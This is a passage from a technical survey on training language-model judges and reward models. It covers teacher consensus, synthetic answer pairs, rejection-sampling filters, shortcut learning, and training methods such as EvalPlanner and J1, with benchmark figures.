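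Developers can also combine several teachers. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a judge of fiction at Alibaba. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair in both orders, and it agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs. The new judge first learned from Gemini's rationales for those pairs. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining human labels and on new pairs for which several leading models, including Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, all agreed in both orders.

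The largest student agreed with the screenwriters on 63.1% of 500 test pairs after the first stage and on 68.3% after the second. Gemini scored 60.0% and Claude 62.0%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the student was roughly level with the teachers after the first stage. These results do not separate the effect of the consensus labels from that of the screenwriters' labels, which the teachers never had.

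Consensus among teachers, as among human annotators, removes independent errors but not shared ones. If three teachers are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, keeping only unanimous verdicts discards 48% of the data and leaves an error rate of about 1.5%.

Now suppose that all three get the same 10% of pairs wrong, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time overall. All three are right on 63.2% of pairs and all three are wrong on 10.1%, so about 14% of the labels that pass the filter are wrong. This case may be closer to practice, given how often Jin and colleagues found language models agreeing.

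Strict filters also remove difficult examples. The remaining pairs are mostly easy for the teachers, so a student trained only on them learns little about the cases where its teachers fail.

### Are fine-tuned judges just classifiers?

Most early judges did best on tests built much like their training data. Huang and colleagues tested four of them on each other's benchmarks and concluded that fine-tuning had turned them into task-specific classifiers, models that do little besides sort one kind of input into fixed categories.

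The table gives accuracy for the two tests that use pairs of answers. For the Prometheus test, where judges score single answers against new rubrics, it gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the target scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.591 |
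| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.743 |

The sharpest drops occur when a judge has to change format. JudgeLM and PandaLM, trained to compare pairs, did poorly at scoring single answers, and Prometheus, trained to score single answers, did worse than guessing on pairs. Prometheus recovered to 54.2% on the JudgeLM test when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, so part of its failure came from the format rather than from poor assessment of the answers. Losses were smaller between the two pairwise tests, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. All four judges also trailed GPT-4 on multi-turn conversations, with 49% to 55% accuracy against GPT-4's 67%.

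A second set of tests used LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In its four adversarial parts, the other answer looks better but is wrong. The fine-tuned judges were right on 17% to 47% of these adversarial pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing.

Huang and colleagues then asked the judges to assess one quality at a time. Auto-J scored 58.3% and Prometheus 47.9% at spotting false answers to questions, against 72.5% for GPT-4. Both did slightly better with their original prompts, which did not mention factual accuracy. This suggests that they were ignoring the new instruction. On a safety benchmark, however, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

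Other changes to the prompt helped little. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept their old output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

The most direct test of the classifier claim compared three models trained on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with its text output replaced by a small layer that predicts only the label or score. The third was DeBERTa, an older text classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna-7B's size.

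| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.813 |

The ability to write text made almost no difference. DeBERTa fell behind only on the Auto-J test, possibly because many of the texts there were too long for it to read in full. The three models' predictions also resembled each other far more than they resembled GPT-4's. On the Prometheus test, their predictions correlated with each other at 0.95 or above and with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

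Verdicts alone can evidently teach a model to judge, since Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on PandaLM's data that scored about 71% on PandaLM's test. Wang and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained PandaLM itself on verdicts alone, without reasons or reference answers. Its accuracy on the same test fell from 59.3% to 47.3%. That version had apparently learned almost nothing, because the second answer was the better one in 472 of the 999 test pairs, and a judge that always picked it would have scored 47.2%.

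The study gives strong evidence that these judges were narrow, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning made them so, because it compares them mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rather than with the same small models before fine-tuning. Prometheus did better than Llama without fine-tuning, even on outside benchmarks and pairwise choices, so at least in that case the small model had little judging ability to lose.

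Huang and colleagues still see a use for such judges. They measured a judge's confidence in each verdict from the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, and sent the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised average accuracy over four tests from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%. GPT-4 alone reached 78.9%, but with twice as many GPT-4 calls.

### Whether training on many tasks solves the problem

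Later developers widened the training data. Yu and colleagues varied the judging instructions and made about a fifth of their data ordinary conversation, and their model, RISE-Judge, kept roughly the chat ability of a general model of the same size. Xu and colleagues went further by training FARE on five tasks. The table compares the two FARE judges with general models from the same families. When2Call tests whether a judge can recognise when to use a software tool, and ProcessBench tests whether it can find errors in the steps of a mathematical solution.

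| Test | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| PPE correctness | 64.8 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 79.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call | 64.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | 56.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

A single model can therefore learn several judging formats without the collapse that Huang and colleagues found. But the largest gains are on When2Call and ProcessBench, and the training data included examples of both tasks, including preference pairs from When2Call's creators. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to attractive style, the FARE judges score about the same as the general models, so their resistance seems to come more from the base model than from the judge training.

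FARE-8B still behaves like a classifier in that it doesn't depend on writing a rationale. When Xu and colleagues told it to skip the rationale, its average on the four pairwise tests and When2Call rose from 66.0 to 69.2, and its ProcessBench score barely moved. FARE-20B does need its reasoning for some tasks, and its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 when it skipped that step.

There is better evidence that judges can handle new subjects within a familiar format. The POLLUX students came close to their teacher on unfamiliar tasks and criteria, although Martynov and colleagues compared them with other judges, not with the untrained base models. FARE-20B beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points at judging the quality of test cases for code, before any extra training on code.

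Broad training thus answers the objection for formats that the data covers. FARE's main results don't show whether a judge could handle a format it has never seen, because each main test uses one of the five training tasks. A direct test would leave one task out of training and compare the judge on that task with a plain classifier trained on the same data.

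## Building answer pairs whose better member is known in advance

A distilled judge learns its teacher's mistakes because the teacher's verdicts are its labels. Developers can do without those verdicts by taking a good answer, altering it to produce one that should be worse, and labeling the original as better. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages on such pairs, states that the labels are valid only if the change strictly lowers the answer's quality. If it doesn't, the label is wrong or arbitrary, and nobody reads the pair to catch the error.

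If the judge is to write rationales, developers usually get examples by rejection sampling, keeping a judgment whose verdict matches the label.

### Five ways to build a pair

| Construction | Better answer | Worse answer | When the label fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered question | A model answers the prompt | A model answers a similar but different prompt | The second answer also suits the original prompt |
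| Bad answer on request | A model answers the prompt | A model follows an instruction to answer badly | The "bad" answer is correct |
| Planted error | An existing answer | A model writes an answer with a specific fault | The fault is harmless, or the existing answer was already wrong |
| Known solution | A sampled answer that matches the solution | A sampled answer that does not | The matching answer rests on faulty reasoning |
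| Majority vote | The most common of several sampled answers | One of the other answers | The most common answer is wrong |

The altered-question method began as a way to write test items. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used it for much of LLMBar, the benchmark on which several early fine-tuned judges did worse than guessing. For one part of the benchmark, they searched a dataset for a prompt close in meaning to the original. For another, GPT-4 wrote the altered prompt. A weak model answered the original prompt and a stronger model usually answered the altered one, so the wrong answer often looked more polished.

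If the two prompts are too similar, an answer to one may also suit the other, which would make the pair's label wrong. If they are too different, the worse answer is plainly off topic and the judge learns little from the pair. Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by hand and corrected or removed the faulty ones, which is feasible for a benchmark of 419 pairs but expensive for a training set of tens of thousands.

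Asking a model for a bad answer is simpler, but models do this poorly. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most of the results were either correct or obviously wrong, and only 47 such pairs ended up in the benchmark.

More specific instructions work better. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write answers with one of five faults, such as a false fact or a missing part. The sample answer in one of their prompts describes the kookaburra accurately except for the claim that it is native to Korea. They then had GPT-4 check that each answer was wrong. They also built altered-question pairs, for which GPT-4 checked that the two prompts differed in meaning.

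Finally, Park and colleagues discarded every pair that two existing judges both got right, because such pairs were too easy. The checks and this difficulty filter together removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504. However, difficulty filters can increase the share of mislabelled pairs. A judge that correctly assesses a mislabelled pair will disagree with its label, so the pair looks difficult and stays in the data. For example, if 5% of pairs are mislabelled, and the filter removes half of the correctly labelled pairs and none of the mislabelled ones, the mislabelled share rises to 9.5%.

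Labels based on known solutions, as in J1's mathematics pairs, are more reliable but are available only for questions with checkable answers. A response can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and labeling it "better" then trains the judge to accept that reasoning.

Majority voting replaces the solution with the model's own most frequent answer. It needs no answer key, but it fails on questions where the model tends to make the same mistake. *ConsistRM* (2026), which derives labels from the agreement between a model's current and earlier outputs, describes a related danger in self-training, where the model can overfit to its own noisy labels because the training signal depends on the model itself.

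### A worked example

The pair below illustrates the altered-question method.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Original question | By what percentage is 16,200 larger than 12,000? |
| Better answer | The difference is 4,200, and 4,200 / 12,000 = 35%. |
| Altered question, which the judge does not see | By what percentage is 12,000 smaller than 16,200? |
| Worse answer | The difference is 4,200, and 4,200 / 16,200 = 25.9%. |

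The judge sees the original question and the two answers in random order. Both answers are clear and have no arithmetic errors, so the judge must work out which number the question asks about. A model told to answer badly might have written that the difference is 5,000, which a judge could reject without considering the question.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, illustrate their method with a pair in which both answers are correct. The user asked for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". One answer called the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase, but both reached 35% by the same calculation. The judge found no error in either and chose the first because "percentage difference" was the more specific term. A judge trained on this example learns to prefer one correct answer over another for a trivial reason.

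### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang and colleagues, at Meta, used the altered-question method to train a judge without human preference labels. Training started from a seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They took prompts from WildChat, as Meta later did for J1, and used a second model, Mixtral, to sort them by category. They kept the 20,582 prompts classed as reasoning because they expected these to be challenging.

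Mixtral answered each prompt. It then received the prompt and its own answer, and had to write a related but different question and a good answer to that question. The second answer became the worse member of the pair.

In each round of training, a model wrote 15 judgments of every pair. The researchers discarded judgments that disagreed with the label, chose one of the rest at random, and dropped the pair if none remained. They also balanced the data so that the better answer came first as often as second. They then fine-tuned Llama on these judgments and used the resulting judge to write judgments for the next round. They expected the judge to produce correct judgments for more pairs as it improved, which would enlarge the training set.

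Each round started from the seed model instead of the previous judge, so mistakes from one round could reach the next only through the judgments that passed the filter.

The table gives scores on RewardBench for this judge and for one trained by the same procedure on the human labels of HelpSteer2.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
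| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

The overall score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 in five rounds, and a majority vote over 32 judgments per pair raised it to 88.7. The starting figure slightly exaggerates the gain. It matches the score Lambert and colleagues list for the seed model, a figure that includes a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. The seed model's four scores in the table average 76.1, so the like-for-like gain is about 12 points.

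After one round of training, the judge trained on human labels from HelpSteer2 scored 85.6 and the judge trained on synthetic pairs scored 83.9. The synthetic judge moved ahead in later rounds, as the human-label judge levelled off at 87.0. This lead comes entirely from Chat Hard, the section with trick questions and subtly wrong answers. Averaged over the other three sections, the best human-label judge scores 91.3 and the fifth-round synthetic judge 89.7. A score-only reward model that NVIDIA built from the same Llama model and HelpSteer2 reached 88.8 overall, so the synthetic pairs roughly matched the best result from the human labels.

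Chat Hard resembles the synthetic training data. In Lambert and colleagues' breakdown, 226 of its 456 pairs come from the two parts of LLMBar in which the wrong answer responds to a different but similar prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect training on this kind of pair.

But resemblance cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of prompts evidently mattered as well as the method. When Wang and colleagues built pairs from WildChat's coding prompts instead, one round of training lowered the Chat Hard score from 58.9 to 55.9 but raised the safety score from 69.2 to 85.3.

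One round of training on bad answers written on request gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, against 83.8 for the altered-question method. The gap fits with GPT-4's difficulty in writing plausible bad answers, but it may also reflect the benchmark's contents, since RewardBench has many more altered-question pairs than requested bad answers.

Gains were smaller on pairs of ordinary answers that people had compared. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, close to GPT-4's 79.1%, and most of that gain came in the first round. Disagreement among human annotators limits how high any judge can score on such pairs. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and position-consistent accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

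Some position bias also remained. The fifth-round judge scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when it always came first. Random ordering and balanced labels keep the training data from rewarding a preference for one position, but they don't remove a preference the model already has.

The method also depends more on people and other models than its name suggests. As with J1, people wrote the prompts, and training started from a model already tuned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a seed model reasonably aligned with human preferences. They did not test models smaller than 70 billion parameters.

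The first round was also partly distillation, because Mixtral wrote the judgments as well as the answers. When Llama wrote both, the first-round score was 81.4 instead of 83.9. Meta later reused pairs built this way to train the judges EvalPlanner and J1 with other methods.

### Pairs for judging descriptions of images

For images, the judge has to check an answer against the picture as well as the prompt, and human labels are scarcer. Lin, Hu and colleagues (*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, 2025) trained such a judge from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which both wrote the answers and judged them. Their method used about 400 GPU hours, and they estimate that equivalent human labels would have cost $500,000 to $1 million.

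The researchers took 100,000 prompts with images from an existing collection and built pairs in two ways. For captions and other long answers, the model wrote an answer and then changed one or two details, keeping the length and style the same. For questions with short answers, it answered each one 16 times. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, it became the better one, and a randomly chosen different answer became the worse one. The "majority" answer can therefore be one that the model gives less than a third of the time.

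The current judge then assessed each pair with the answers in both orders. Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge chose the right answer both times. The share of data that passed rose from 19% in the first round to 43% in the fourth. They trained each new judge starting from the previous one, unlike in the Self-Taught Evaluator.

The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of image-related answers, rose from 0.383 to 0.538 in four rounds, despite a drop from 0.521 to 0.488 in the third. The final score was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama-3.2-90B, but below GPT-4o's 0.624. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so the judge went from well below chance to slightly above it.

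The gains were largest on types of error that the constructed pairs cover. Accuracy rose from 0.304 to 0.514 on hallucination, where an answer describes things that are not in the image, but only from 0.549 to 0.596 on reasoning.

On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, the overall score rose less, from 0.499 to 0.539. The safety score barely rose, from 0.317 to 0.329, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because none of their pairs contained deliberately toxic or biased answers. But in the text-only experiment, safety scores had risen sharply without any training data specifically about safety. The text judge started from a much larger model, which may have already learned more about harmful content.

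The researchers also compared majority voting with the collection's own answer keys. On the two groups of questions with short answers, judges trained on majority-vote pairs scored about 9% higher, in relative terms, than judges trained on answer-key pairs. Part of the difference arose because more majority-vote pairs passed the judging filter, which made the training set larger, but some of it remained when both sets were the same size. This may be because majority voting selects questions the model can answer consistently, so its judgments of them are better reasoned, but the experiment did not test this directly.

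### What the filter lets through

Rejection sampling can look like a safeguard against wrong labels, but it offers little protection if a pair needs only one matching judgment out of 15. Suppose a pair is mislabelled, and each judgment independently picks the truly better answer with probability 0.8. The filter drops the pair only if all 15 judgments pick that answer:

P(a mislabelled pair survives) = 1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 0.96

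So about 96% of mislabelled pairs would survive filtering. On average, three of the 15 judgments would match the wrong label, and the judge would train on one of them. If 10% of all pairs were mislabelled before filtering, 9.7% would be afterwards. When two answers are equally good, as in the percentage example, at least one of the 15 judgments would almost always favour the labelled answer, so the pair would survive.

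This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but real samples are not. The judgments come from one model reading the same text, so they tend to agree. If all 15 always agreed, they would count as a single judgment, and a mislabelled pair would survive 20% of the time. The real rate for a judge with 80% accuracy probably lies between that figure and the calculated one.

A stricter filter that required at least eight of 15 independent judgments to match the label would keep only 0.4% of mislabelled pairs. But it would also remove almost every correctly labelled pair that the judge gets right only 20% of the time. A judge's verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish a difficult pair with the right label from an easy pair with the wrong one.

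Requiring the judge's verdicts to match the label in both orders can remove most mislabelled pairs, but it also discards many correctly labelled ones. With one independent judgment in each order and the same 80% accuracy, 4% of mislabelled pairs and 64% of correctly labelled pairs would pass. The share of mislabelled pairs would fall from 10% to 0.7%, but the filter would discard 42% of the data.

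All of these filters check only the verdict, so a correct verdict with a bad rationale can pass. Lin and colleagues give an example with two captions for a picture of a red bus, one of which calls the bus blue. The first-round judge chose the right caption, but it accepted both colours as accurate, and its stated reason was that the caption was more detailed and engaging. By the third round, the judge's reason was the other caption's wrong colour. The researchers also compared early and late rationales for 20 examples without knowing which was which, and preferred the later one in 55% of cases and the earlier one in 10%.

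Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score the rationale separately, rating whether its claims are true and follow from the evidence, whether it covers the differences that matter, and whether its points support the verdict. They multiply the three ratings, each between 0 and 1, and take the cube root, so one very low rating reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average is 0.63.

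Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments per answer pair from two models. When all eight reached the right verdict, they trained the judge to prefer the judgment with the best-rated rationale over the one with the worst-rated, if the two scores differed enough. A judge built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench with this training and 73.5% when only the verdict counted. The corresponding position-consistent accuracies on JudgeBench were 52.0% and 48.3%. People supplied the verdict labels in this experiment, but models rated the rationales, so the models' rating errors can still enter the training data.

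In a related approach, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the rationale, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons receives little reward.

### How judges learn the marks of the construction

Even if every label is right, a judge can learn shortcuts from the way developers build the pairs. The same procedure produces all the worse answers, so they may share features that the better answers lack.

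Published examples show some of these marks. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 altered prompts in a consistent way, often swapping a phrase for a related one. In a sample pair from Lin and colleagues, the original caption describes glass skyscrapers that reflect the afternoon sunlight, while the altered one describes a quiet suburb whose 10-to-15-storey colonial buildings "absorb the evening moonlight". A reader can guess which caption is false without seeing the picture, so a judge could learn to reject odd descriptions instead of checking the image.

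The writer's identity can also mark an answer as the better or worse one. GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the worse answers in the OffsetBias data, while the better ones came from various sources. Park and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers in existing datasets and judges had learned to favour its style. But they warned that the new pairs could create the opposite bias, and advised using them only alongside other data.

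They followed that advice in their own experiments, training one judge on about 268,000 existing examples and another on the same examples plus the 8,504 new pairs. Adding the new pairs raised average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial parts from 63.7% to 76.3%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench from 73.7% to 77.9%.

Park and colleagues then removed each kind of pair in turn. The table gives accuracy over all of LLMBar and over two sets of MT-Bench labels, so the figures differ from those above.

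| Training data | LLMBar | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Without altered-question pairs | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| Without planted-error pairs | 77.6% | 77.1% |

Training on the altered-question pairs improved the judge greatly on LLMBar, much of which uses the same construction, but hardly at all on MT-Bench. The planted-error pairs gave smaller but more even gains. A judge can therefore improve much more on constructed tests than on ordinary answers. The judge may still have learned a real skill rather than a superficial cue, because LLMBar also tests whether a judge can tell if an answer addresses the question.

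*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a shortcut. It studies judges that read the record of an AI agent's work and identify the step where the agent went wrong. One set of records came from an agent playing a text game about household tasks. The benchmark's creators had added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err, then let it continue. They therefore knew the faulty step in advance, just as the builder of a planted-error pair knows which answer is worse.

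The procedure made the planted error easy to locate. The agent normally wrote down its reasoning at each step, but the steps after the error contained none. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error in 310 of 311 records (99.7%).

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, twice each, and tested them on tasks absent from their training data. They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task, written by another model, and left the error unchanged. The table gives the share of records in which each judge found the faulty step.

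| Judge | Original records | With added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 64.0% to 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the others lost at most 9. A further test supports the view that the fine-tuned judges relied on where the reasoning stopped. Adding one generic sentence to every step after the error lowered their accuracy by 1 to 59 points. Xu and Gao also tested two of the four fine-tuned judges with that sentence added to every step before the error, and neither lost accuracy.

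The larger fine-tuned judge still beat its untrained version on the changed records, so it had learned something besides the end of the reasoning, possibly a second shortcut. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step's reasoning in isolation found every planted error in the original records, and 91% after the researchers added text. It could not compare a false claim with what had happened earlier, so either the faulty steps stated their mistakes plainly enough to stand out, or the instruction that caused the errors left recognisable wording. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

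Shortcuts do the most harm when a judge has to detect errors that nobody planted. Xu and Gao trained a word-based classifier on another benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. It found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1, without special training, found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The planted and natural errors came from different types of task, which may account for part of the gap. When the researchers looked at only one type of task, the classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

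These judges identified faulty steps and wrote no rationales, so the losses may differ in size for judges that compare answers. The mechanism could be the same, however, since training rewards reliance on any feature that predicts the label. A high score on held-out pairs built the same way doesn't rule out the problem, because those pairs contain the same telltale features.

Developers can design the data to make shortcuts, such as preferring longer answers, less useful to a reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a model both worsen good answers and improve bad ones, changing one relevant quality at a time. The edited answer is therefore sometimes the better of the pair and sometimes the worse, so signs of editing no longer reveal which is which. The method also adds pairs labelled as ties, some made by putting two answers to one question under an unrelated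 question, where neither helps. Training then penalises a reward model that prefers the longer or more polished answer.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training by adapting a test that Xu and Gao used on step-by-step records. The developers would train a simple classifier to pick the better answer without the information needed to judge it, which is the original question for altered-question pairs and the image for captions. In the percentage example, nobody can tell whether 35% or 25.9% is correct without the question, so the classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does much better across the dataset, the answers contain clues about which one is labeled better.

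## Training judges to reason by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling keeps the judgments whose verdict matches a pair's known label and discards the rest. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning also use the judgments that reach the wrong verdict, so the judge learns what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum. A request for a wedding speech has no single right answer, but a program can still check a judge's choice between two speeches if the developer already knows which is worse. The program compares the judge's verdict with the developer's label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the label is wrong, the program rewards the wrong verdict. It also ignores everything the judge writes before the verdict, and a judge that guesses earns the reward half the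 time.

### EvalPlanner

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge called EvalPlanner at Meta. It writes a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, applies the plan to two answers, and gives a verdict. When the researchers generated training data, the model wrote each plan before it saw the answers, so it could not write the plan to justify a verdict it had already reached.

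In one example, a user asks for a restaurant's name and type from a sentence about "a French pub called The Phoenix". One answer adds the location and price, which the user did not ask for. The judge plans to check for the right attributes, the right values and any extra information. It correctly prefers the shorter answer, but it also makes the doubtful objection that both answers say "pub" instead of "French pub". Rewarding the judge for its verdict would reinforce that objection too.

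The training data consisted of about 17,600 answer pairs from the Self-Taught Evaluator and 4,100 pairs of right and wrong solutions to MATH problems. For each pair, the model wrote five plans and carried out each one four times in each answer order, giving 40 judgments. Saha and colleagues then matched judgments that reached the right verdict with ones that didn't. If a plan led to three right verdicts and one wrong one in a given order, it produced three training examples. If all four verdicts were right or all four were wrong, it produced none.

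Training began with supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments, followed by two rounds of DPO. For a good and a bad judgment of the same pair, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P is the probability the judge assigns to a judgment, P₀ is the probability a frozen copy assigns to it, and β controls how far the judge may move from the copy.

Saha and colleagues intended this to improve both the plans and their execution. In their formula, however, the two judgments in each example begin with the same plan. The plan contributes equally to both terms and cancels out, so DPO directly trains only the execution. Only the fine-tuning stage trains planning directly.

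EvalPlanner's first DPO round used 5,000 pairs. The second used the other 17,000, with new judgments from the judge trained in the first round. Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0 on RewardBench, EvalPlanner reached 92.3 after one round and 93.9 after two. A single round on all the pairs reached 92.5, so fresh judgments helped more than extra pairs did.

A smaller experiment with 2,500 MATH problems separates the effect of reasoning from that of DPO. Training on verdicts alone raised the RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.2, fine-tuning on correct reasoning raised it to 86.8, and adding DPO raised it to 90.5. Most of the gain therefore came from DPO, which contrasts good judgments with bad ones, while imitating written reasoning added little beyond training on verdicts alone.

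The benefit on harder tests depended on the starting model. On JudgeBench, training raised the score of the version built on Llama-3.1 from 50.3% to 50.9%, and that of the version built on Llama-3.3 from 48.6% to 56.6%.

### How J1 learns from its own judgments

In EvalPlanner, the judgments stay fixed throughout each round of training. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on nearly the same pairs but had the judge write new judgments as it learned. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

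1. The current judge writes several judgments of the same pair, five in J1's case.
2. A program gives each judgment a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. The optimiser makes the tokens of above-average judgments more likely and those of below-average judgments less likely, with limits on the size of each change.

The result of the third step is called the advantage:

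advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of five judgments are right, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right judgment then has an advantage of 0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage of −2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs where some judgments are right and others are wrong.

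The same arithmetic makes mislabelled pairs harmful. Suppose a pair is mislabelled and four of five judgments pick the better answer. Those four correct judgments each get an advantage of −0.5, and the mistaken one gets an advantage of 2. Rejection sampling would also train the judge on the mistaken judgment, but it would not push the judge away from the correct ones. GRPO ignores a mislabelled pair if all five judgments disagree with the label. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its judgments are independent, this happens for about a third of mislabelled pairs.

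The table compares the 70-billion-parameter J1 with its starting model and with EvalPlanner. Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs of answers in which only one answer meets every constraint in the prompt. Scores on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are position-consistent accuracy.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | EvalPlanner-70B | J1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
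| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| PPE correctness | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| PPE human preference | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

J1 improved substantially on tests where one answer is demonstrably better. On PPE's human votes it gained only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error for about 10,000 comparisons. The gain was probably small because J1 learned from its labels to spot wrong solutions and answers to the wrong question, while many votes depend on taste.

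The RewardBench score is not an independent test of J1, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to report. Saha and colleagues chose their version using 300 pairs held out from the training data. RewardBench also resembles part of J1's training data, as it does for the Self-Taught Evaluator.

Results for the smaller judges show that RewardBench can be misleading. An 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 83.0 on RewardBench, up from 69.5 for its starting model, but scored slightly below its starting model on JudgeBench and PPE correctness. J1-8B improved on all three benchmarks, rising from 32.3% to 42.0% on JudgeBench and from 54.7% to 59.2% on PPE correctness. This comparison at 8 billion parameters is the best evidence that J1's training method is better than EvalPlanner's. At 70 billion parameters, J1 leads by only 3.4 points on JudgeBench,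 which has just 350 pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1-70B with a version of the same Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, which included long reasoning from its R1 model. That version came close to J1 on PPE correctness, with 71.1%, but scored only 46.0% on JudgeBench. General training in reasoning evidently did not make its verdicts reliable when the order of the answers was switched.

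J1's rationales often list criteria, draft a reference answer and recheck the two responses. Whitehouse and colleagues describe these as learned habits, but their prompt included explicit instructions to give criteria, a comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. Training may have made the judge better at following those instructions rather than leading it to discover the strategy.

Other teams use the same reward differently. For *CompassJudger-2* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues collected correct judgments by rejection sampling and added a loss on the verdict token alone. This loss pushes the right verdict's log-probability above the wrong one's by a set margin, so that the verdict influences training more than it would as one token among hundreds. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) tried both reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward and an offline method in which a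 separately trained critic helps construct good and bad examples of reasoning.

### Rewards for consistency and judges that score one answer

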